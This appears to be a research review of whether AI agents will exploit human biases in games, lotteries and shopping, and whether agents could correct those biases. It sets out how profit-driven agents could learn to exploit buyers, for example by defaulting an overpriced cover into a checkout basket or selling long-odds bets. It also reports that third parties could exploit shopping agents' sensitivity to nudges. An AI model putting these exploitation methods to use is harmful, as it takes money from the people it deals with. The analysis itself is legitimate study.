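They overstate it in another way. The proofs assume that the person never drops a habit, even after losing a hundred rounds in a row. The agent also has to know the person's habit, or at least have a list of possible habits, and some of these look identical when the rules of the game are unknown. For example, a person who always plays the best reply in rock-paper-scissors behaves exactly like one who always plays the worst reply in a reversed game where rock beats paper. An agent that cannot tell these two apart cannot guarantee an average above zero, though it could easily beat either one if it knew which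 it was facing.

Blum and Dutz leave habits with a random element to future work and note that some random strategies would keep the agent from profiting. Suppose a person follows the habit in a fraction h of rounds and otherwise chooses rock, paper or scissors with equal probability. An agent that knows the rules and the habit wins the habitual rounds and breaks even on average in the others, so its average profit is h per round. A habit that governs one round in ten still earns the agent 0.1 per round, but the agent needs many more rounds to detect it than if the person always followed it. Zheng and colleagues could detect a habit in fewer than half of the people they examined.

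### A bet that every prospect-theory buyer accepts

Habits only matter when people play repeatedly, but a buyer who misjudges probabilities can lose money in a single transaction. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) shows that a firm that cares only about average profit can make that profit as large as it likes by offering a gamble to one prospect-theory consumer. The result holds under conditions that virtually all versions of the theory in use satisfy.

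The parameters that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992 show how a seller can profit from a buyer who overweights small chances. Suppose a ticket costs 100 and wins with a chance of one in 1,000. Losing the 100 has a value of −129.5, and the 99.9 per cent chance of losing it has a weight of 0.988, which gives a weighted value of −127.9. The one-in-1,000 chance of winning has a weight of 0.0145, more than fourteen times its probability. The buyer therefore accepts if the gain has a value of at least 127.9 / 0.0145, or about 8,850, which corresponds to a gain of about 30,600. The prize must also cover the price of the ticket, so the seller has to offer about 30,700. This costs the seller an average of 31 per ticket, leaving a profit of 69.

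Longer odds are better for the seller:

| Chance of winning | Smallest prize the buyer accepts | Seller's average cost | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2,190 | 110 | −10 |
| 1 in 100 | 6,430 | 64 | 36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,700 | 31 | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.6 million | 3.6 | 96 |

What drives this is that the weighting curve bends more sharply than the value curve. For a very small probability p, the decision weight is close to p^0.61, while the value of a gain G is G^0.88. To keep the buyer interested as p falls, the prize has to grow in proportion to p^(−0.61/0.88). The seller's average cost is p times the prize, so

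$$\text{average cost} \propto p^{\,1 - 0.61/0.88} \approx p^{\,0.31}$$

Making the prize a thousand times less likely cuts the seller's cost by a factor of about eight. If the exponents were swapped, with 0.88 for the weighting and 0.61 for the value, the power of p would be negative and rarer prizes would cost the seller more.

With a stake of 100 the seller can never make more than 100, but the stake can grow too, so the profit is unbounded. Multiplying the stake and the prize by 1,000 scales the value of both outcomes equally, so the buyer who accepted the one-in-1,000 ticket also accepts one that costs 100,000 and pays 30.7 million. The seller's average profit is then about 69,000, all of it from the buyer. In Ochs's game the person's loss went to nobody, but here the agent's gain equals the person's loss, so the bet fits the definition of exploitation exactly.

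Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, have a proof of a few lines for a simpler buyer, who misweights probabilities but has no loss aversion and values money in proportion to its amount. Let x be the chance of winning and w its weight, with w larger than x. The buyer wins an amount a with probability x and otherwise pays a × w/(1 − w). At those terms the buyer is indifferent, and the seller's average profit is

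$$a \cdot \frac{w - x}{1 - w}$$

This is positive and grows without limit as a increases. With the 1992 weight of 0.13 for a 5 per cent chance, the buyer would accept a bet that pays 1,000 with that chance and otherwise costs about 152, and the seller would make 94 on average. The full prospect-theory buyer in the table would reject this bet. Loss aversion and the curve of the value function together protect that buyer, but they stop doing so once the prize is rare enough.

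A seller can exploit a gambler through a series of smaller bets instead of one enormous one. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack follow a prospect-theory gambler who is naive, meaning unaware that their plans will change. At every moment the gambler intends to stop after losing a little more and to carry on after a gain. That plan combines a large chance of a small loss with a small chance of a large gain, which probability weighting makes attractive. After the small loss, the gambler makes the same plan again. In a casino with unfavourable odds this person plays until bankrupt, and Ebert and Strack point out that no "malicious" third party has to arrange it. The odds can also be quite ordinary. If value is roughly proportional to money for small sums, a bet that loses money on average can attract the gambler even when the chance of winning is as high as 7.2 per cent.

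State lotteries are the nearest thing to a real market in such bets. *The Optimal Design of State-Run Lotteries* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2021) found that ticket sales respond more to changes in the jackpot's expected value than to changes in the price or the smaller prizes, as they would if buyers overweighted the smallest chances. In its survey, signs of bias such as difficulty with numbers accounted for 43 per cent of lottery spending. Direr (2014) worked out which lottery would earn a firm the most from buyers who misweight probabilities. Under some preferences consistent with experiments, that lottery has a spread of prizes with an extremely long tail. A seller that tried only to maximise profit could therefore arrive at something like a jackpot even if it knew nothing about lotteries.

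### What limits the profit

Nobody has seen a firm make unlimited money this way. The economists who derived these results mostly treat them as a problem for prospect theory. Liu and colleagues call the consequences absurd, and Ebert and Strack conclude that probability weighting combined with naivety gives unrealistic predictions. An argument that AI agents will exploit people has to account for whatever has stopped existing sellers from taking all of people's money.

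The most obvious limit on a buyer's losses is how much money the buyer has. A buyer with savings of 10,000 can lose no more than 10,000. This limit offers little protection. *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers* (Hinnosaar, 2016) shows that the seller's profit depends mostly on how much the buyer has, and hardly at all on what the goods are worth to the buyer.

Hinnosaar also asks whether banning lotteries would help, and describes an auction that doesn't use one. The highest bidder wins and pays either nothing or a very large sum T, depending on whether the second-highest bid passes a threshold. The losers pay nothing. Since nobody knows the others' bids, each bidder faces a large chance of getting the goods free and a small chance of having to pay T. The seller's profits are unbounded if, after probability weighting, large losses matter less and less to the bidder as they grow.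 Hinnosaar holds that essentially all the usual forms of prospect theory meet this condition, but the 1992 parameters don't. With those parameters, the weight of a one-in-T chance shrinks like T^−0.69 while the pain of losing T grows like T^0.88, so the weighted loss grows with T and deters the buyer. The auction does work on someone who can declare bankruptcy, since beyond a certain point a larger debt makes no difference to them.

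Rival sellers are a second obstacle. If one agent offers a prize of 3.6 million at one in a million, another can offer 50 million at the same odds and price, pay out 50 on average, and take all the customers. In Azevedo and Gottlieb's model, this competition never reaches a stable outcome, because for any lottery there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer. The model therefore can't be used to predict how much profit would remain under competition. Karle and Peitz found that when buyers are loss-averse and judge prices against a reference price, targeting advertisements more precisely can make firms compete harder, and firms may earn more by targeting less precisely. Competition doesn't protect a person who deals with only one agent, such as the one running the checkout page they are already on.

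Buyers may also doubt that the prize will be paid, but general suspicion protects them little. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the seller will refuse to pay treats a one-in-a-million chance of winning as one in two million. By the same arithmetic, that buyer needs a prize of about 5.9 million instead of 3.6 million. An honest seller still pays out less than 6 for every 100 it takes in. The buyer is safe only if disbelief grows with the size of the prize, which seems plausible for an unknown website but less so for a state lottery.

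The strongest evidence against the theorem concerns the parameters. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it comes up heads and collects a prize that doubles with each toss. The expected payout is infinite, but people will pay only a little to play. Blavatskyy showed that prospect theory accounts for their caution only if the exponent of the value function is below that of the weighting function. The conventional values, 0.88 and 0.61 respectively, fail this condition. The seller's unbounded profit comes from the value function having the larger exponent, so people's reluctance to play suggests that they would also refuse the most extreme tickets. The thesis *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences* reports that typical versions of prospect theory cannot reproduce both low bids for this game with a capped prize and a second well-known pattern in people's choices between gambles.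 Harrison and Swarthout tested the 1992 version of the theory on laboratory choices in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, and write that it "needs to do a much better job of explaining the data".

The objection is strongest at odds of one in a million, where nobody estimated the curves. It is much weaker at odds of one in 100, where the seller in the table already keeps 36 of every 100. So the profit probably shouldn't be called "unbounded", but a good deal of it remains.

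The seller needs to be free to offer bets. *Gacha Game* (2022) models selling to prospect-theory buyers. It allows payments only from the buyer to the seller, and notes that profit would be unbounded if the seller could pay out unlimited money. Liu and colleagues find that the seller earns nothing extra from buyers' misweighting of probabilities if it must charge a fixed price and can randomise only over which goods the buyer gets, with each possible bundle containing the next smaller one.

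### Why nobody has to intend it

So far the agent has known which bias it was facing. The argument for why an agent would look for one is older than AI agents. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999), the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that manufacturers would end up manipulating consumers' perceptions whether or not anyone at the firm understood the psychology, because packaging, prices and advertisements that work on biased buyers bring in more money, and firms keep what works. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that in markets generally, if people have a weakness that can be exploited for profit, someone will exploit it, and that this doesn't require unusually wicked people. Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) applied the argument to software. A firm that deals with its customers through a screen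 can record how each of them behaves and tailor its approach to that person's weaknesses.

This argument fits an agent trained by reward better than it fits a firm. A human sales manager may have scruples, or worry that a neighbour will find out. If an agent's objective is profit alone, the buyer's interests count only where they affect profit.

Return to the phone shop, where the cover costs the seller 10 on average and the buyer will pay far more to keep it than to add it. Suppose the agent doesn't know this and has four offers to try:

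| Offer | Buyer's response | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Optional extra at 15 | buys | 5 |
| Optional extra at 40 | declines | 0 |
| In the basket at 15 | keeps it | 5 |
| In the basket at 40 | keeps it | 30 |

An agent that tries each offer a few times and then repeats the most profitable one will put the cover in the basket at 40. The instruction to increase profit is enough to produce this behaviour, even though nothing in the agent's program refers to loss aversion or reference points and its designer may never have heard of them. Experiments have tested this reasoning with adversaries trained on records of human choices and with language models acting as sellers.

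There is a general reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. If a person's behaviour is fixed, an agent that knows about it can do at least as well as one that doesn't, because it can always ignore the knowledge, and usually it can do better. Training that rewards payoff therefore pushes agents towards using any regularity in what people do, including biases. In a contest where one side wins what the other loses, any gain from using a bias comes at the person's expense. Blum and Dutz warn people of "the danger of using behaviorally-biased strategies in competitive settings".

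But an agent with an incentive to exploit a bias may not find a way to do it, or the way it finds may stop being profitable. A shop that depends on returning customers loses money if they discover what they paid for the cover, and an agent rewarded for profit over several years has a reason to charge less than one rewarded for today's sales. Learning by trial and error also works badly for the bets that looked most lucrative. An agent that sells 10,000 tickets at odds of one in a million has only a 1 per cent chance of ever paying a prize. If it never paid one, its records would look the same whether it had promised 3.6 million, at an average cost of under 4 a ticket, or 360 million, at an average of 360. It would quickly learn that people buy such tickets, and could sell them at a ruinous average loss for years without noticing.

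## The case that people are hard to exploit

The players and buyers in those theorems never learn, so the players keep a losing habit for as long as the game lasts and the buyers accept any ticket that scores well under prospect theory. Sceptics reply that real people are harder to exploit. A person in a contest can limit their losses by being unpredictable, and an agent that tries to exploit someone exposes itself to being exploited. Some biases also protect people from exploitation. And in experiments going back to the 1960s, people have often beaten the machines they played against.

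### How equilibrium play limits losses

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every two-player zero-sum game has a value, the average payoff each player gets when both play perfectly, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least that average against any opponent. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, calls this guarantee "perfect defence". In matching pennies, for example, choosing by a fair coin flip provides this guarantee even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

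People are poor at choosing randomly without an aid such as a coin, but nearly random choices are almost as hard to exploit as random ones. Against the students in Wang, Xu and Zhou's rock-paper-scissors experiment, an opponent who knew only how often they chose each action would do best to play paper every round. The opponent would win 36 per cent of rounds and lose 32 per cent, an average net gain of 0.04 wins a round. To do better, the opponent would have to predict each choice from the result of the previous round.

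Equilibrium play guarantees less when the game isn't zero-sum. In Ochs's game, where the person wins 4 if both players choose A and 1 if both choose B, the person chooses A half the time in equilibrium and averages 0.80. But if the AI chose B every time, a person playing this way would average only 0.50, while the AI would still get its usual 0.50. The person can guarantee an average of 0.80 by choosing A one time in five, which yields 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 if the AI chooses A and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 if it chooses B. This safe strategy differs from the equilibrium one, and the person has to work it out.

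### What the exploiter risks

Suppose an AI agent plays Even in matching pennies and the person playing Odd shows heads 60 per cent of the time. If the agent shows heads with probability p, it gains 0.2 × (2p − 1) a round on average. If the person notices and switches to tails, the agent loses 2p − 1 a round on average. For any p above one half, this loss is five times the gain. An agent that always shows heads therefore loses on average if the person outguesses it in more than one round in six.

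*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) works out when an agent can exploit an opponent without taking this risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was never possible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), which explains and adapts their method. The agent starts with equilibrium play and keeps a running total, which starts at zero. After each round, it adds its strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's move, minus the value of the game. While the agent sticks to equilibrium play, the total grows only when the opponent makes a move that lowers the opponent's own expected payoff against that play, a mistake that Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. The agent may then leave equilibrium play, but only for strategies that would lose no more than the running total in the worst case.

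An agent receives no gifts in matching pennies. If it chooses by tossing a coin, heads and tails are equally good replies, so a person who shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses nothing by it on average. The agent's account therefore stays at zero, and it has to keep tossing its coin. The same is true of rock-paper-scissors.

If the game also has a rule that Odd forfeits 1 for taking too long, the first forfeit raises the account to 1, and the agent can safely show heads for certain in the next round. If Odd also shows heads, the account rises to 2. If Odd shows tails, the account falls to zero and the agent goes back to tossing the coin. The agent may lose the 1 it would have kept by tossing the coin throughout, but its average result never falls below the value of the game, which is zero here.

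Jeary and Turrini tested their version on two variants of Kuhn poker, a tiny poker game in which each player puts in 1 and receives a single card. One variant had six cards and the other four bet sizes. The agent played 1,000 hands against programmed opponents, and they repeated each match 40,000 times. One opponent chose at random and another stayed close to equilibrium. The agent's average winnings per hand were:

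| Game | Opponent | Equilibrium play | Safe exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cards | random | 0.141 | 0.270 |
| Six cards | close to equilibrium | −0.038 | −0.036 |
| Four bet sizes | random | 0.239 | 0.583 |
| Four bet sizes | close to equilibrium | −0.027 | −0.010 |

The agent was at a disadvantage because it moved first, and against a perfect opponent it would lose 0.061 a hand with six cards and 0.056 with four bet sizes. The six-card results support the sceptics, since adapting to a nearly competent opponent added only 0.002 a hand. Adapting added 0.017 with four bet sizes, where players can make more kinds of mistake.

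The column for equilibrium play, however, shows that an agent that learned nothing about its opponent still won 0.141 a hand from the random player, because that player kept making mistakes that lose money against equilibrium play. The poker program Libratus beat top professionals with a strategy of this kind. So in games where mistakes lose money against equilibrium play, an agent can profit from a person's errors without taking any risk.

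### When a bias works as a commitment

In the ultimatum game, two players have 100 to divide. One proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 rather than get nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 99.

A responder who rejects anything below 30 out of anger at a low offer is irrational by this standard, because turning down 29 forfeits 29. But a proposer who knows about the threshold has to offer 30 to get a deal. A payoff-maximising responder ends up with 1, while the stubborn responder gets 30. The threshold acts as a commitment because it makes credible a threat that a purely rational responder would never carry out. Loss aversion had a similar effect in Ochs's game, where it raised the average payoff of a person who regarded the smaller prize as normal.

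Stubborn people can protect the others as well. Suppose the proposer cannot tell who is stubborn. Offering 30 brings in 70 for certain, while offering 1 brings in 99 from everyone except the stubborn. Offering 30 earns more on average once more than 29 per cent of responders are stubborn, and everyone then gets 30. But an agent with a record of each person's past choices can offer 30 to those who would refuse less and 1 to the rest.

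*The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019), a review of 90 experiments with computer players, reports that when sellers post prices in laboratory markets, human buyers sometimes refuse to buy at high prices, and that this disciplines the sellers. In many of these experiments, programs took the buyers' place and bought at any price below what the goods were worth to them, so they never punished a seller for a high price.

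However, people may not hold to a threshold when they face a machine. In an ultimatum experiment that March describes, Winter and Zamir introduced programs that made low, moderately low or fair offers, and people's behaviour moved towards that of the programs. In a bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people who faced programs playing the equilibrium strategy moved closer to equilibrium and continued to play that way when they later faced other people. If thresholds depend on what people are used to, a company whose agent makes millions of offers could gradually lower those thresholds.

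### How people play against machines

March concludes from the 90 experiments that people often change their behaviour when a computer replaces a human opponent, generally becoming more selfish and more rational. March also found that people often learn to exploit the computer, even if it responds to their choices and they knew little about it beforehand. In some settings, however, sophisticated programs beat them.

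People can behave very differently when they play with computers. In public-goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, people contribute about half as much when the other players are computers. In a trading experiment by Akiyama and colleagues, the gap between an asset's price and its true worth was 50 per cent smaller when a person traded with programs playing the equilibrium strategy. Farjam and Kirchkamp found smaller price bubbles when traders merely thought that computers might be in the market.

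The increase in rationality should be discounted somewhat, because many participants had an easier problem to solve. Thirty-one of the studies used computers mainly to simplify the experiment. Of these, 25 used programs that played an equilibrium strategy, and 19 told participants exactly what the strategy was. Much of the difficulty of a game lies in guessing what the other player will do, and customers would probably still have to guess, because a company is unlikely to tell them how its sales agent works.

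The experiments with zero-sum games are a better test, since participants usually knew little about the program. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) summarises several of them. In 1962 Lieberman had people play 200 rounds against an opponent that used the equilibrium mixture for the first 100 and then, without warning, switched to an exploitable one. They gave the best reply about 20 per cent of the time at first and about 70 per cent by the end. In a similar experiment, Fox's participants reached 75 per cent against a computer that mixed its two actions 60 to 40.

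People also beat programs that reacted to them. In 1967 Messick matched people with fictitious play, a follow-the-leader algorithm of the kind Blum and Dutz showed how to exploit. If such a program plays Even in matching pennies and the person has shown more heads than tails so far, it will show heads next, and the person can win by showing tails. Messick's participants earned well above the value of the game, and more still when the program used only the last five rounds. Spiliopoulos later tried versions that looked for patterns in people's play, and people could generally exploit those too.

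### Detecting a weakness without profiting from it

Shachat and Swarthout's own experiment shows how machines can detect exploitable play and still fail to profit. They used two algorithms that economists had designed to describe how people learn. Both keep a score for each action, raise it when the action earns a high payoff, and convert the scores into probabilities of choosing each action. They fitted both algorithms to the choices of 20 pairs of people in one game, and one of the algorithms to the choices of 15 pairs in another. New pairs then played 23 rounds against each other, after which each person unknowingly faced an algorithm for the rest of the session. March left the published version out of the review because of this deception.

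The first game is zero-sum, and in equilibrium each player chooses left two-thirds of the time. In the second, each player chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 2 or nothing, depending on the other player's choice.

The algorithms were good at detecting exploitable play. In four of the six combinations of game, role and algorithm, the further a person strayed from equilibrium, the further the algorithm moved towards its best response, and the relationship was almost linear. Pairs of people showed no such relationship. But the algorithms didn't move far enough to take full advantage. One person chose the safe action every time, so the algorithm could have earned 2 a round by always gambling. It gambled about 70 per cent of the time, which would give an average of about 1.7. In four of the six combinations, the algorithms' earnings did not differ significantly from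 what people earned in the same role. In the other two, people earned significantly more.

Part of the explanation is that Shachat and Swarthout had set the algorithms up to imitate people, and the rule for turning scores into probabilities kept their responses weak. A programmer who wanted profit could make the algorithm always take the highest-scoring action, but then it would be about as predictable as fictitious play, which people had learned to beat. A simple learning algorithm therefore has the same problem as the agent in matching pennies, because it earns little unless it responds strongly, and its opponent can exploit a strong response.

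### Taking advantage of cooperative machines

People also take more from a machine that cooperates with them than from a person who does. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. Each participant played a game once, for small sums of money, with either an anonymous person or an AI agent whose choices imitated those of earlier human players.

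In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. In chicken, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting if the other cooperates, but the worst result for both comes when both defect. In the reciprocity game, the AI has already given up a safe payoff to be kind, and the person finally decides whether to share the proceeds or keep everything. These are the shares of people who cooperated:

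| Game | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

The difference in the stag hunt was not statistically significant. In that game, a player who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating, so even a selfish one has no reason to defect. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a person would, so distrust doesn't explain the other differences. They also felt less guilty after taking everything from a kind AI than from a kind person. Repeat experiments that described the AI differently found the same result in the trust game and a weaker effect in chicken.

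Karpus and colleagues call this exploitation, although people were taking advantage of the machine's cooperation rather than a bias. They can do so only if the machine keeps cooperating. When 75 per cent of second players share, trusting them earns the first player about 53 points on average, well above the 30 guaranteed by ending the game at once. When 34 per cent share, trusting them earns about 24, so an agent that maximised its own payoff would learn to end the game at once. People would then get 30 points instead of the 70 or 100 they got from the trusting AI. Karpus and colleagues similarly predict that machines that learn to expect less cooperation from people may cooperate less themselves.

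### Expecting the machine to be clever

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested whether people reason differently when they believe their opponents are language models. The experiment used a guessing game known as the beauty contest, in which three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. In equilibrium everyone picks 0, but in practice people pick much higher numbers because they reason only a few steps ahead or expect others to.

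At a university laboratory, 72 students played first against one another and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, without learning any results in between. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The share who picked 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the models, six explained that the models would reason their way to 0, and four that the models would cooperate.

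Some of the change may be due to practice, since everyone played the models after playing people. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people came first, before participants had any practice. Without that session, the gap in average choices shrinks from 6 to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant, though picking 0 was still about three times as common against the models.

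The students had overestimated their opponents, as both models picked 50. Against two players at 50, any lower number wins the whole prize, so a student who picked 0 did as well as one who picked 29. The models are several generations old, and the experiment doesn't show how well today's models would play. It does suggest that people become more careful when they think a machine is clever, and that caution should help them more now that machines are more capable.

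### What carries over to agents that model their opponents

Few of the machines in these experiments tried to exploit anyone. Many played fixed strategies, some imitated people, and the two chatbots answered one question each. People did worse against programs with more suitable strategies. March cites two studies in which sophisticated trading programs outperformed people in markets where buyers and sellers post offers continuously. In an experiment by Duersch and colleagues, people competed with programs in a market with a few sellers. The people beat many simple learning rules, including fictitious play, but did not beat a rule that simply imitated.

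Newer methods also ease the trade-off between responding too weakly and becoming exploitable. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built a poker agent that limits its worst-case loss to a fixed amount. The agent records how often the opponent takes each kind of action, and treats a habit as real only when it is statistically confident that the frequency is more than 10 percentage points from equilibrium. It then solves a version of the game in which the opponent follows the suspected habit with some probability and plays freely the rest of the time. Before using the resulting strategy, the agent calculates how much a perfect opponent could win from it, and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds the limit. If the agent is wrong about the habit, it may gain less than expected, but its average loss stays within the limit.

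The trade-off between gain and risk can be much better than in matching pennies. Against one opponent with many small flaws, a strategy based on the assumption that the opponent followed the suspected habit half the time captured 46 per cent of the available gain with 6 per cent of the risk of a full best response. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) sets a similar limit on worst-case losses, even for moves that the agent makes only to learn about its opponent.

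An agent needs time to collect evidence of an opponent's habits, though. Li and Huang's main matches lasted 800 hands, and in a larger version of the game the agent could confirm few habits in short matches. An agent that acted immediately on partial evidence lost 0.66 chips a hand to one opponent. In matching pennies, it takes about 200 rounds to tell a person who shows heads 60 per cent of the time from a fair coin, using the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection). For a person who shows heads 52 per cent of the time, it takes almost 5,000 rounds, and few people play that many against the same agent.

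A company's agent can get around this by combining records from many customers. Differences between people reduce the profit but don't eliminate it. Suppose 40 per cent of people follow a certain habit in rock-paper-scissors and everyone else chooses at random. An agent that assumes everyone has the habit breaks even on average against the random players, so it makes 40 per cent of the profit it would make if the assumption were true. It would lose money only against people with the opposite habit.

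Li and Huang's opponents followed scripts, so their results don't show how the agent would fare against people who change their play when they lose. Lieberman's participants did change their play, but it took them many rounds. In another of Shachat and Swarthout's experiments, people began to exploit a computer's mixture only when it was more than 15 per cent away from equilibrium. An agent could stay below such a threshold. If it showed heads 55 per cent of the time against the person who shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the person might never notice, and the agent would earn 0.02 a round, a tenth of what it would earn by always showing heads.

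An agent selling in a shop risks less by being noticed than one playing poker. A poker player who spots the agent's strategy can take its money. A buyer who spots an overpriced phone cover in the basket can remove it, but the shop loses only that sale, and the agent can still offer the cover at 40 to everyone else. The buyer can cost the shop more by leaving altogether or warning other people, but has to notice the price first.

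## The case for agents that correct biases

An agent that can predict that a buyer will keep an overpriced phone cover in the basket could use that prediction to save the buyer money. Researchers have tried having agents change how a person's options appear, advise or train the person, or decide on the person's behalf. Each approach can help, but the agent first has to identify what the person would want without the bias.

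### Changing how the options appear

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices without removing any option or changing its payoff. The best-known example is enrolling employees in a retirement plan unless they opt out. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) reports that automatic enrolment in US plans raised participation among new hires from 49 to 86 per cent. The phone cover in the basket also works because people tend to leave defaults alone. But many savers say they want the nudge. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) cites a study in which 68 per cent of participants in such plans thought they were saving too little.

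People usually design nudges by intuition and trial. Callaway and colleagues had a computer do it, on the assumption that people reason sensibly but find thinking costly, so they look at a few facts and then decide. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe the decision as a series of thinking steps, each with a cost. In their experiment, a thinking step was a set of clicks that revealed one hidden payoff, at a point per click.
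2. List the changes a nudge may make. Here it could make some payoffs cheaper to reveal, up to a total saving of 6 points.
3. Write the goal as a number to maximise. Here it was the value of the option the person chose, minus the cost of the clicks.
4. Predict what the person would do after each possible change, and search for the change with the highest score.

They tested the method on 150 people recruited online, who chose repeatedly between six options whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Participants averaged 89.66 points a game with the computed nudges and 81.55 when the program reduced the cost of clicks at random. Better choices accounted for 7.6 points of the difference and lower click costs for 0.5.

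However, the program knew the hidden payoffs when it chose which ones to make cheaper to reveal, so it could have simply told people the best option. The result shows that people choose better when someone who already knows the answer directs their attention, but not that an adviser could help them in a market where nobody knows the answer.

*Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023) describes a later version of the method, which reveals a few payoffs at the start of each game. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, report that people averaged 163 points when the program revealed six payoffs at random, 170 when it picked three of the six for being extreme, and 175 when it computed the best three to show. The crude rule of picking extreme payoffs therefore produced more than half of the gain over random selection.

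A separate experiment tested defaults in a similar game. Without a default, people averaged 161 points, and 51 per cent of the time they chose the basket that a simple rule would have recommended. When that basket was the default, they chose it 88 per cent of the time, and the average score was higher, at 175, because the rule was a good one.

The method does not require the goal to be the person's own. Callaway and colleagues list other goals that a designer could enter at step 3, including the probability that the person picks a particular option. A shop could enter its profit and leave the other steps unchanged. Researchers have also made the reverse substitution, training an adversary on human choices to even out the players' earnings instead of maximising its own. So a customer who sees only the finished checkout page would need some test to tell which goal the designer had entered.

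### Advice and training

Advice tells people what to do without changing the display. In another of the basket games, the program suggested a basket at random and revealed one of its high prizes for free. People took the suggestion 35 per cent of the time when it came at the start and 25 per cent when it came after they had made a provisional choice. Their average scores were 171 and 174 respectively, against 171 without any suggestion. People treated the advice with some suspicion, and it did not lower their average scores. They would be just as suspicious of good advice, so an adviser can't count on people following it as readily as they accept a default.

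Training aims to change how the person reasons. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies* also describes thinking as a series of steps that each take effort, but uses a computer to search for the best way to think rather than the best display. The computer finds a rule of thumb for what to examine next and when to stop, chosen for the best balance between good decisions and effort. People can then learn the rule. In the phone shop, a useful rule would be to multiply the repair bill by the chance of a breakage before looking at the price.

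A person who has learned that rule can also use it in the next shop. Some evidence suggests that such lessons last. In the bargaining experiment by Johnson and colleagues, people who had played against equilibrium programs continued to play that way against other people. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) reviews this kind of help and distinguishes it from nudging. Two related proposals also leave more of the decision to the person. *The citizen choice architect* (Reijula and Hertwig, 2020) proposes that people choose which nudges to apply to themselves, and *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues for AI that asks people questions instead of steering them.

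Companies have less reason to offer training than nudges, even to customers they want to help. Training removes a bias for good, while a nudge leaves it in place for the company to use later, perhaps when its interests and the customer's conflict. A company that expects such a conflict may therefore prefer to nudge, even when training would serve both sides better today.

### Letting an AI delegate decide

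A person can avoid their own biases by letting an AI agent choose for them. Cherep and colleagues gave the basket games to 14 language models. Without nudges, GPT-5 did slightly better than people, scoring 167 points against 161 in one game. Delegating helped less than a good nudge, since people reached 175 with the computed nudges. GPT-5 averaged 172 when the program revealed payoffs at random and 180 with the computed nudges.

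Most of the models were easier to nudge than people. Four of them, including GPT-4o and o3 Mini, accepted the default basket every time, while people accepted it 88 per cent of the time. Eight models took the early random suggestion significantly more often than people did. Following suggestions lowered the models' scores. Most scored between 137 and 166 in those games, while people stayed above 170.

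Stronger reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, generally behaved about as people did, but this depended on how much they reasoned before each step. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99 per cent of defaults and 64 per cent of early suggestions. More reasoning made it less compliant, but in the default game low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning over 100 times as much. These models are at least a generation behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates will have changed. But buyers probably still have an incentive to save money on reasoning, and one who uses a cheap agent to buy a phone may well end up buying the cover too.

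The games were simple grids of numbers, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), by the same group, tested shopping agents on realistic websites. Cherep told Dolan (*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, 2026) that these agents were also sensitive to nudges, and that third parties could exploit this to influence the agents people delegate to.

Delegates that negotiate have other weaknesses. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it. Each model haggled over a price against a copy of itself 100 times. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40, the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80, and neither side was told the other's figure. The rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for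 Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by opening offer and by final price gave the same order.

Some of that correlation arises because Ríos and colleagues expressed both the opening offer and the final price as a share of the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. If the seller opened at 50 and settled at 45 in every game, both shares would still rise and fall together as the cost and the limit changed. The opening offers are better evidence that the models weren't calculating carefully, because the offers clustered at 50 and other multiples of five regardless of the seller's cost.

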